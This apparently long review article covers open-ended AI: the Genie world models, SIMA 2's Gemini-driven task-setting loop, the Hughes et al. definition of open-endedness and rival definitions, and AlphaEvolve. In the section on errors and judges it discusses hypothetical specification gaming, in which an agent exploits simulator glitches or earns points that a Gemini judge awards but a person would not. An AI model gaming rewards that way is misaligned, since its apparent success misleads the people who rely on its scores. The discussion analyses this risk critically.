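*Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) built a small copy of Genie and got better images and better control by supplying the true actions instead of inferring them. However, inferring actions makes it possible to train on unlabelled video, which is much more plentiful than video with recorded actions.

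Bruce and colleagues used the first Genie to help train an agent from videos, not inside a generated world. They used its latent action model to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game almost certainly absent from Genie's training data, and trained the agent to imitate the expert. With as few as 200 examples to link the latent actions to real buttons, the agent did as well as one trained on the expert's real actions throughout.

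### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Later versions moved to 3D and became much faster and more stable:

| Version | Starts from | Speed | How long a world stays consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (February 2024) | An image | About 1 frame per second | Memory of 16 frames |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | An image | Real time only at lower quality | Up to a minute, but 10 to 20 seconds in most examples |
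| Genie 3 (August 2025) | Text or an image | 24 frames per second | A few minutes, with about a minute of visual memory |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | Text or an image | Real time | A few minutes |

Genie 2 added keyboard and mouse control and could redraw parts of a scene that had gone out of view. *Genie 3* added events that a user can trigger by typing, such as a change in the weather or a new character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) suggest that such events could prepare agents for unexpected situations.

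Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a world model with more realistic movement and physics, which uses Gemini, Google's family of large models for text, images and video, to help keep its worlds coherent. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that it is also Google's first real-time world model to generate sound. Only selected testers have access so far. gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) reports that the longest session lasts about two minutes, up from one.

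### SIMA 2 and how well it plays

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) to follow natural-language instructions in many video games instead of maximizing its score in one. Its only inputs are the instructions and the screen image, and it acts through a keyboard and mouse, so researchers can place it in a world generated by Genie without modifying it.

Its successor, SIMA 2, came out in November 2025 (SIMA Team, 2025). The team started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Gemini model, and trained it further, mostly on recordings of people playing. In some sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, largely on tasks people had suggested, after removing any that a person couldn't finish in time.

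Training on human play greatly improved results. Without it, Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of the automatically scored tests, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. But game training also lowered the original model's scores by about 15% on competition mathematics and 20% on science questions.

The main tests used games from SIMA 2's training but started from situations it had not seen. Where possible, a program judged success from the game's internal state or from text on the screen. For some tasks the text had to stay on screen for several seconds, so an agent could not pass by briefly opening the right menu by accident. When no program could judge a task, five people rated each video.

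SIMA 2 succeeded on 65% of tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The first SIMA had scored higher on its original, easier tests. The people knew the games well but often ran out of time when they had the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds, so a comparison under those limits makes the agents look closer to human skill than they are.

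The team also tested the agents on two games that it had kept out of training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while the first SIMA did so in two. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, the first SIMA could do little more than open the map or pick up a nearby object. ASKA is the cleaner test because it came out only in 2024, whereas Gemini could have learned about Minecraft from the large amount of material online.

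People who had never played these games succeeded on 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching that level. But the human scores come from first attempts, and people usually worked out the game within two or three tasks.

### Gemini as task setter and judge

SIMA 2 can keep learning in a new game without further human play. The loop has four steps:

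1. One Gemini model looks at the current scene and sets a task that seems achievable.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, where 50 counts as success. It takes off points for unnecessary actions.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the loop starts again.

The task setter can also identify the skills on which the agent scores badly and set more tasks to practise them. This serves the same purpose as AdA's regret-based selection, but the task setter can describe any task in words instead of picking from a pool.

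The SIMA Team first tested the loop in the game ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game.

In a second experiment, Gemini set the tasks, but the researchers told it to focus on skills that help a player progress, such as crafting and building. SIMA 2 struggled with ASKA's crafting menu at first but learned to use it. The improved agent got much further through the game than the original and built a shelter within an hour, with a person giving it instructions.

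The last experiment used worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the researchers tested it in natural landscapes, on tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The SIMA Team calls this the first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model.

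### How far this is from an unlimited curriculum

These experiments show that an agent can act and improve in generated worlds, and that some of the improvement carries over to different scenery. Parker-Holder and Fruchter go further and say that world models make it possible to train agents in an "unlimited curriculum". SIMA Team similarly suggests that its agent could invent and learn tasks endlessly.

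Nothing published so far comes close to testing that. In the Genie 3 experiment, the researchers divided the worlds and tasks into practice and test sets themselves, and most of the tasks involved finding the way to something. A curriculum would require a program that generates new worlds in response to the agent's weaknesses, which the experiment did not have. The researchers also did not measure whether new kinds of behaviour kept appearing. More than a year after Genie 3, Google DeepMind still lists creating worlds where agents like SIMA learn new skills as a future application of Genie 4. In the heise online interview *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the Genie researchers said they were thinking mainly of robotics and disaster simulation.

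Short sessions are the most obvious obstacle. Each frame depends on earlier generated frames, so mistakes build up. If an object has a 99% chance of staying correct each second, the chance that it is still correct after a minute is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, and after five minutes it is about 5%. Genie 3 and 4 evidently do better than this, but a few minutes is still too short for a ten-minute game of StarCraft or the hour that SIMA 2 had to build its shelter. The world model's limited memory could also teach agents bad habits. If a key tends to vanish once the agent has been away for two minutes, the agent has no reason to remember where it left the key.

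Genie 3 and Genie 4 also have trouble simulating several independent agents in a shared world, which currently rules out most of what the manifesto proposed. An agent can explore a new generated world, but two learners could not reliably play hide-and-seek in it.

### Errors, judges and the limits of human video

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to surf on boxes because of a quirk in the simulator's rules, which a programmer could find and change. A learned simulator has no such rule to correct. In one of Genie 2's outtakes, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. An agent trained for long enough could learn to use errors like this. For instance, if a locked door is sometimes open when the agent looks away and back, an agent rewarded for getting through might learn to repeat this until the door opens. SIMA Team reports no such exploits, but an agent asked to find a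 mushroom would gain little from them.

An early robotics demonstration with Genie 4 has a related weakness. A Gemini model writes a step-by-step plan for a robot, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. Given a caption about picking up a cup, Genie 4 may show the robot succeeding even if the movement would have failed in reality. Genie 3, by contrast, received SIMA's actions but not its goal.

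Using Gemini as the judge is another possible source of specification gaming. SIMA Team adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions to agree with people's preferences on a small set of videos, but an agent that trains on the scores for many rounds may find behaviour that Gemini scores highly but a person would not. Since SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, the two may also make the same mistakes. If both mistake a water barrel for a rain collector, the agent earns points for walking to the wrong object.

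The same kind of judge also measured progress on the fixed ASKA tasks, so "better than experienced players" means that Gemini scored the agent higher. The shelter is stronger evidence, because the game itself determines whether a player can build one. A Genie world has no hidden game state to check against, but human raters could watch the videos, as they did in SIMA 2's main tests.

Even with perfect scoring, it is unclear whether a simulator trained on recorded video can teach an agent anything that people don't already know. Genie can generate scenes that look different from its training videos. The first version, trained only on platform games, could animate sketches and photographs, and it made the foreground move faster than the background, as in a scene with real depth. Such a model might also predict what happens when familiar physics combines in new ways, which would allow many new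 tasks.

AlphaZero could discover new strategies in chess because the rules give the exact result of every legal move, including moves nobody has tried. Genie has to predict the result of an unfamiliar action from similar things in its training videos. If an agent invents a new kind of tool, Genie will show a plausible result that may be wrong. The simulator is therefore least reliable when the agent does something original, and researchers can tell a discovery from an error only by testing it outside the generated world.

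## The 2024 paper: is open-endedness essential for superhuman AI?

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues raised a broader version of the problem with simulators that learn from recorded video. They argued that training on ever more human data is unlikely to produce artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They held that an ASI must be open-ended, and proposed building one by combining foundation models, such as language models, with methods like self-play and automatic curricula. Their paper argues for a position instead of reporting experiments, and much of the argument depends on what "open-ended" means.

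### Novelty and learnability

The definition involves a system that produces a sequence of artifacts and an observer who tries to predict them. An artifact can be anything the system outputs, such as a policy, a design or a proof. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. E[ℓ(t, T)] is the expected loss, averaged over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

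- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at any point, there is always a less predictable artifact further in the future.
- **Learnability:** for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more artifacts the observer has seen, the easier each future one is to predict.

In the paper's informal example, the system is a research lab, the artifacts are its papers and the observer is a student at another lab. Here are some invented losses that fit the definition:

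| Papers the student has read | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Paper 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | – | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | – | – | – | 3 |

The losses decrease down every column, so the papers are learnable. Along each row, a harder paper always comes later, although a student who has read only the first paper finds the fourth easier than the third. The lab is open-ended only if this pattern continues beyond the fifth paper. In Lisa Soros's informal description, an open-ended system leaves people "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

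The novelty condition is weaker than it sounds, because the increases in loss can be tiny. Losses of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on satisfy it without ever reaching 1. The learnability condition is very strict, because it fails if the lab publishes a single paper that doesn't help the student predict later ones.

### From a noisy television to AdA

Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to several systems:

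| System | Artifacts | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television showing random noise | Frames | No | Yes |
| The same, switching between random channels | Frames | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | Policies during training | Yes, for human experts | Yes |
| AdA | Copies of the agent during training | Yes, for about a month | Yes |
| Foundation model trained on fixed data | Outputs | No, for an observer who can model the data | Yes |

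A television with a single pixel is enough to show why noise fails. Suppose each frame is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and an observer who has seen t frames predicts their average. The expected squared error for any later frame is

E[ℓ(t, T)] = ¼ + 1/(4t).

This error falls from 0.5 after one frame to 0.2525 after 100, so the television is learnable. But the error doesn't depend on T, so no future frame is harder to predict than the next one, and the television is not novel.

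Suppose someone keeps switching to a new channel with its own arbitrary pattern of noise. The observer may find each channel novel, but the old channels give no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't help the observer predict it.

AlphaGo won with moves that professionals would rarely have played. People could study these moves and improve their results against the program, but it kept finding policies that beat even people who had learned from its earlier policies. With AdA, the observer tries to predict what the agent will be able to do next. This is possible because task selection leads AdA to acquire skills in an order that people can follow.

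A foundation model trained on fixed data fails to be open-ended for much the same reason as the noisy television. The model has learned the distribution of its training data, so a capable enough observer could learn it too and would then find nothing new in the model's outputs.

These verdicts rest on argument rather than measurement. For instance, nobody asked Go players to predict AlphaGo's next policy and recorded their errors. The paper suggests ways to measure this, including collecting human ratings, using language models as judges, or training a predictor while the artifacts arrive. Others have also applied the definition by argument. *ROTATE* (2025), which presents a regret-based method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, explains how its own system satisfies both conditions.

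### Who is watching, and for how long

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. The paper gives the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never learn from them. An aerospace engineering student would find them both novel and learnable. An alien with far greater knowledge would understand them but see nothing new. An oracle that knew the perfect strategy for Go would find none of AlphaZero's policies novel. An average player would find them novel early in AlphaZero's training but would eventually be unable to learn from them.

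Hughes and colleagues treat people as the most important observers, because they want AI to produce things that people value. They also require the observer to choose the loss function in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent some interesting ones and declare the system open-ended.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. A system is infinitely open-ended if it meets the conditions over any period, however long, and finitely open-ended if it does so only up to a time horizon τ. AdA's horizon is about a month, after which its new abilities appear to level off. The novelty formula needs a small adjustment for finite periods, because the last artifact in a period has no later one to exceed it.

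An observer's memory can also limit the time horizon over which a system is open-ended. Suppose someone reads Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty. At first each article helps the reader understand later ones, but eventually the reader starts to forget. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, so a longer history stops helping and learnability fails. In a narrow field such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader might instead understand every article and no longer find any novelty.

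### A random walk passes the test

The definition has a gap that doesn't show up in either television example. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin at every step and moves a counter up by 1 for heads and down by 1 for tails. Its artifacts are the counter's successive values, which form a random walk. Hughes and colleagues don't discuss this case, and the derivation that follows is not from a published source.

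The counter is equally likely to move up or down, so the best prediction under squared error is that it will stay where it is. The error in predicting artifact T at step t is then the sum of the n = T − t moves in between. Call these moves ε₁ to εₙ, each +1 or −1. When the sum is squared, the n squared moves each equal 1, and the products of different moves average zero because the tosses are independent. The expected loss is therefore

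E[ℓ(t, T)] = E[(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)²] = n = T − t.

The counter is novel because the observer's loss rises by 1 for each additional step ahead it predicts, and learnable because the loss falls by 1 for each step it waits before predicting. By this definition, a system made of a coin and a counter is infinitely open-ended, even for an observer who understands it completely.

Hughes and colleagues say that taking the expected loss removes the effect of pure chance. This is true for the television, where every frame contains the same amount of chance, but not for a random walk, where chance accumulates and the distant future is always less certain than the near future.

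The paper's appendix gives a second definition, in which later artifacts must take more bits to describe, but any given artifact must take fewer as the observer's history grows. The random walk also meets this definition if the number of bits is averaged in the same way. Specifying the counter's position one, two, three and four steps ahead takes an average of 1, 1.5, 1.81 and 2.03 bits.

The problem is that the observer's predictions improve even though the observer learns nothing about how the system works. Someone who has watched 1,000 tosses knows where the counter is now, but can predict the next toss no better than someone who has watched ten. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) makes the closest published point, that a history driven by computer-generated noise may look perpetually novel without being open-ended intelligence.

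### How to repair the definition

One possible fix is to subtract the part of the loss that comes from chance. Hughes and colleagues suggest this for practical use, since real experiments can only estimate an expected loss, and they cite a method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). In the random walk, chance accounts for all of T − t, so subtracting it leaves zero, and the walk is then neither novel nor learnable.

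However, this works only if the observer knows that the coin is fair. Suppose the observer instead estimates the average move from the t moves seen so far. The expected squared error of that estimate is 1/t. A prediction n steps ahead multiplies the estimate by n, and so multiplies its squared error by n². After subtracting chance, the remaining loss is

(T − t)² / t.

This still rises with T and falls with t, so the walk passes again, although the observer has only one number to learn.

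The appendix also gives a relaxed form of learnability, which requires only that the probability of a longer history making a prediction worse is at most some small δ. The random walk fails this version. The observer's prediction two steps ahead is exactly right half the time and wrong by 2 otherwise. After one more toss, the updated prediction is always wrong by 1, so the extra information makes the prediction worse half the time. But the relaxed condition would also exclude many systems that an observer can learn from, because one unlucky observation can easily worsen a prediction.

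A better fix would be to measure how much the observer's understanding improves. Schmidhuber proposed something similar in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), where data is interesting while an observer is learning to compress it better. A dark room is boring because the observer can already predict everything in it, and white noise is boring because the observer can never learn to compress it.

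Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a more precise measure. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. Researchers can estimate it roughly by training a model on the data and calculating the area between its loss curve and its final loss.

A repaired definition could require that the total structure an observer learns keep growing at a steady rate. The random walk would then not qualify, because the observer can learn only how biased the coin is. Each doubling of the number of tosses adds only about half a bit to that estimate, so the observer learns no more from the second million tosses than from the second thousand.

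The gap matters less for systems like AlphaGo, which people clearly learned from. An observer might also choose a loss function that ignores the counter, and Hughes and colleagues say that the choice of loss is how an observer's interests enter the definition. But then those interests, rather than the two conditions, rule out the random walk.

### Rival definitions

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues had proposed a simpler definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023). They call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. Such a process must never end and must produce infinitely many different things.

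The weakness is that an undemanding observer will accept trivial processes as open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is to count to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Another agent might aim for ever higher speeds that approach its maximum. They suggest using more demanding observers, or requiring an agent to invent new kinds of goals as well as new goals of the same kind. The 2024 definition handles counting better, because once an observer has noticed the rule, the loss is zero for every future number, so counting is not novel.

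Some artificial-life researchers use a stricter definition. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes one by Wolfgang Banzhaf and others that compares a system with a model of it. Variation produces new examples of things already in the model. Innovation adds a new type of thing to the model, and transformation adds a new concept, which changes the terms in which people describe the system. Only a system that keeps producing innovations and transformations is open-ended. A simulation whose fixed code determines everything that can happen in it does not qualify, so this definition would probably exclude both AlphaGo and AdA.

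Zhu and Van Roy (2026) criticise the 2024 definition in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, pointing out that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without getting better at anything. Their own definition uses the bit-equivalent of a reward, which is the amount of information an agent needs about its environment to earn that reward. For example, if a prize is behind one of eight doors, finding it every time requires 3 bits. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

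Zhu and Van Roy analyze open-endedness in bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. They prove that a bandit with a finite number of actions is never open-ended, because the agent never needs more information than it takes to identify one action. Several standard kinds of bandit with infinitely many actions are not open-ended either.

Their example of an open-ended bandit is essentially an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward. That amount is positive for only about 16% of switches, but because the row is endless, the agent can always earn more by finding further good ones. An agent limited to a fixed number of switches runs out of things to learn, while a standard algorithm called Thompson sampling tries to turn on infinitely many at once. A modified version of Thompson sampling learns at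 the required rate.

Unlike the 2024 definition, this one ties learning to improvement. But the agent with the switches keeps doing the same thing, which would be mere variation under Banzhaf's definition. Zhu and Van Roy have a good test for whether useful knowledge keeps growing, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge is of new kinds.

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argued in 2023 that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point, because an open-ended system will eventually move outside any model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model. They studied eight long runs of a simulation in which small programs copy one another and parasites exploit them. General measures were enough for only part of the analysis, and the researchers had to develop new ones for particular innovations that arose in the arms race.

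Hughes and colleagues reply that their definition is objective once the observer is specified, so researchers can test it with experiments and theorems. They add that reasonable observers might eventually agree if they all made predictions using something like Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation and favours simple ones.

That answers the charge of subjectivity better than it answers Stepney and Hickinbotham. The observer has to choose the loss function before seeing the system. If the observer of a simulated ecosystem measures only body shape, and the organisms then evolve language, the loss will not measure the most important change. Letting the observer change the loss later would fix this, but would also allow the cheating that the rule is meant to prevent.

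### The argument in four steps

The case for open-endedness in Hughes and colleagues can be set out as follows:

1. An ASI can do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. To do this, it must keep discovering things that no human knows, which makes it open-ended.
3. Passive training on a fixed dataset is unlikely to produce this ability.
4. Foundation models combined with open-ended methods can produce it.

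The first step is a definition, and the second depends heavily on what the "wide range of tasks" includes. If the range includes scientific research and invention, an ASI has to make discoveries almost by definition. The last two steps are predictions about which kinds of training will work, so no definition can settle them.

The title's claim that open-endedness is "essential" depends on the first two steps, while the practical advice depends on the others. Someone could accept that an ASI must be open-ended and still expect it to come from a method that the paper doesn't cover.

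### Superhuman skill without endless novelty

AlphaGo itself raises a problem for the second step. It was open-ended during training, while it kept producing new policies. A finished copy with a fixed network produces no new policies, yet it can still beat every human player. An AI could likewise be superhuman at medicine, engineering and a thousand other existing jobs without producing an endless series of discoveries.

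Hughes and colleagues accept a similar point about AI-generating algorithms, which automatically learn how to build general AI. If such an algorithm's objective were to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, it could stop producing anything new once it succeeded.

The best reply is that people keep learning. A medical AI with fixed knowledge might outperform every doctor today, but doctors will discover new treatments and face new diseases, and the AI will eventually fall behind unless it can learn too. To match human society over the long run, an AI therefore has to keep making some discoveries. This makes the second step convincing for an AI that is supposed to outdo people at research. It is much less convincing for one that only has to outperform them at today's tasks, and such a system could still be extremely powerful.

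### How fixed is "fixed data"?

Two arguments support the third step. The first is the comparison with the noisy television, in which an observer who has learned the distribution of the training data finds nothing more to learn. But no person can learn everything in a dataset drawn from the Internet, so a model trained on fixed data could stay novel to a human observer for a lifetime. Hughes and colleagues partly admit this when they say that such models may appear open-ended because human memory is limited. They treat people as the most important observers, but this argument works only for an observer far more capable than any person.

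The argument is weaker still for an observer with limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned superhuman strategies from rules and an algorithm that are easy to describe. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells follows a few fixed rules but produces stable objects that move and interact in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate the grid, but a limited one has to learn about these objects, and can end up learning more structure than the rules contain. A simple or fixed source of data can therefore keep a limited observer learning for a long time.

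The second argument is more practical. Hughes and colleagues accept that any ASI would have been trained on some total body of data, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. Making discoveries requires trying something, seeing what happens and deciding what to try next, and people seldom record this process in full. Published papers mostly contain the results. The authors also expected that good text and images would run short and that progress from larger passive datasets alone would soon level off.

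This case is reasonable but hard to test, because developers periodically retrain models on new data, including text from conversations with people and output from earlier models. The paper acknowledges that the data is then not really fixed. It also concedes that a model with fixed weights could combine ideas in new ways within its context, the text it is currently working with, if something outside the model checked the results. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) accordingly places current systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents, with language models that have lasting memory somewhere in between.

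Retraining also changes which system might be open-ended. If a company trains a model, people use it to make discoveries, and the next model learns from what they publish, then the company, users and models may be open-ended together although no single model is. People would still supply much of the novelty. Language models have made important discoveries of their own since 2024, but developers had also trained them by reinforcement learning, so their success is little evidence of what passive training could have achieved alone.

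### Four proposed routes

In support of the fourth step, Hughes and colleagues argue that foundation models and open-ended methods make up for each other's weaknesses. Self-play can make discoveries but only in a narrow game, while a foundation model knows about many subjects and has absorbed a sense of what people find interesting. They describe four overlapping ways to combine them:

- **Reinforcement learning:** An agent's own actions determine what data it gets. A foundation model can act as a "proxy observer", which stands in for a person and steers the agent towards things that a person would find novel and learnable. Earlier systems relied on simpler signals, such as AdA's prediction errors.
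- **Self-improvement:** A model proposes hypotheses or solutions, checks them with tools such as search engines and simulators, and learns from the results. It needs a way to judge its own work that doesn't depend on people rating every answer.
- **Task generation:** A program keeps setting tasks that are difficult but still learnable, which addresses the manifesto's "problem problem". The tasks could come from websites or from world models such as Genie.
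- **Evolutionary algorithms:** A language model alters programs or pieces of text and helps select the best. It can make meaningful changes, whereas random ones would usually break a program. In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch found new mathematical results by evolving programs in this way.

SIMA 2's later training loop combined the first three, since Gemini set the tasks and scored the attempts the agent learned from. The paper compares the general approach to the scientific method, in which people form hypotheses, test them and add the results to what they know.

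All four routes need a reliable way to recognise a good result. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, consider this one of the two main obstacles to open-ended AI and call it the "verifier gap". They observe that AI has made discoveries fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easy and automatic. A new drug, by contrast, may take years to test. New concepts are the hardest to check, because the problems that would show their value may not exist yet.

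The other obstacle is the "vocabulary gap", the difficulty of inventing such concepts. Cao and Yang suggest that a concept is worth adding if it shortens the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own description. It should also make it possible to solve some problems that were previously too hard for the available computing power.

For example, suppose a definition takes 10 lines and shortens each solution from 8 lines to 4. With two problems, the total rises from 16 lines to 18, so the definition isn't worth having. With five problems, it falls from 40 to 30. A program that evaluated the definition after two problems would discard it, even if hundreds more problems were coming.

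Cao and Yang wrote in July 2026 that no current system could form a concept as basic as number without having learned any mathematics from people. That is a very demanding test, since no individual person has to do it either. But they do identify a real gap in the paper's fourth step, because a foundation model that has learned what people already find interesting may be a poor judge of ideas whose value people haven't yet discovered.

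*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) also raises a simpler objection, that a system can produce novel and learnable artifacts without adequately addressing their meaning or value to people. Hughes and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that a system exploring all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems. They see human guidance as a possible remedy, but say that the problem of directing a system effectively while keeping it open-ended remains unsolved.

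### When people can no longer follow

An ASI might eventually become too advanced for people to learn from. By the paper's definition, it would then stop being open-ended for them, even if its abilities kept growing. Similarly, AlphaZero stops being open-ended for an average Go player who can no longer make sense of its moves. Open-endedness for human observers therefore can't be strictly essential to superhuman AI, because a system could lose it and remain superhuman.

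One possible solution is to make the AI its own observer, which the definition allows. An ASI with a better memory than people might go on finding its own discoveries both novel and learnable. But Hughes and colleagues want open-endedness to produce things people can understand, and open-endedness for the AI alone would not ensure that.

They also argue that people need to understand a system's artifacts well enough to oversee it, and that a system may be unsafe if people can no longer keep up with what it produces. On this view, learnability for people is a requirement for any ASI worth building. That is easier to defend than the claim in the title, but it is about which kind of superhuman AI people should build and does not rule out other kinds.

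## Language models that set their own problems: the evidence since 2024

Hughes and colleagues predicted that language models would make discoveries once developers combined them with methods such as evolution, self-play and automatic task-setting. Researchers have since built models that evolve programs, models that invent problems and solve them, and agents that rewrite their own code. Each system's progress depends largely on how its results are checked.

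### AlphaEvolve: evolution with a language model

DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, evolved single Python functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a successor that can change hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of samples. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which runs any candidate and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

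1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. A Gemini model reads these programs and their scores, and proposes changes to the parent.
3. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve's method can be nested in the same way. With five levels of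 nesting, it multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10% fewer.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%, often by very little. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592.

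Some of the programs it found are simple enough for a person to read. Google needed a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. If a job would use a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. A machine scores −2.4 if the job would take 20% of its processing power and 20% of its memory, while a second machine scores −4.75 if the job would take 10% of its processing power and 40% of its memory. Google's scheduler therefore picks the first machine, and less often leaves a machine with plenty of processing power but no memory. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

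AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a weak form of self-improvement. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive improvements of that size, and that many may not exist.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google regularly used the system to design its AI chips, and that the system had helped mathematicians solve some of the problems posed by Paul Erdős. Google Cloud made it generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement.

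### How much does the evolution contribute?

Novikov and colleagues tested a version without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time. It did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and the spheres problem. This result doesn't show whether evolution is better than other alternatives.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tried two others. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second asks for a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. Neither prefers high-scoring programs as parents. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and gave each method $20 per problem. These are five of the nine problems:

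| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Successive batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

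Successive batches matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent samples did so on four. AlphaEvolve's clearest advantage was on the spheres problem, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution.

On the uncertainty inequality, rewriting the problem helped more than changing the search method. Every method improved the previous record only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. This human-made change produced a gain about twenty times as large. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that current systems are open-ended only in a "confined" sense, because they leave the most important parts of the problem fixed.

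Other accounts of AlphaEvolve fit this. Novikov and colleagues credit the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao with suggesting most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advising on how to state them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

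In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the search process by recording 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, from four open-source systems. A typical run made a few large improvements and did not improve the rest of the time. On mathematical problems, the best program usually had only about six ancestors, so most of the budget went to branches that did not lead to it.

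The models also repeated earlier work, with about 30% of the lines they added identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same branch. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since a changed program can need an old line again. In self-play, a population of past opponents is supposed to prevent such repetition, but the archive of past programs didn't prevent it here.

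Much of the progress late in the evolutionary runs came from tuning numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and let a standard optimiser adjust only the numbers in them. With 24 evaluations, the optimiser matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. On one geometry problem it reached 0.886, while the evolutionary run had ended at 0.521.

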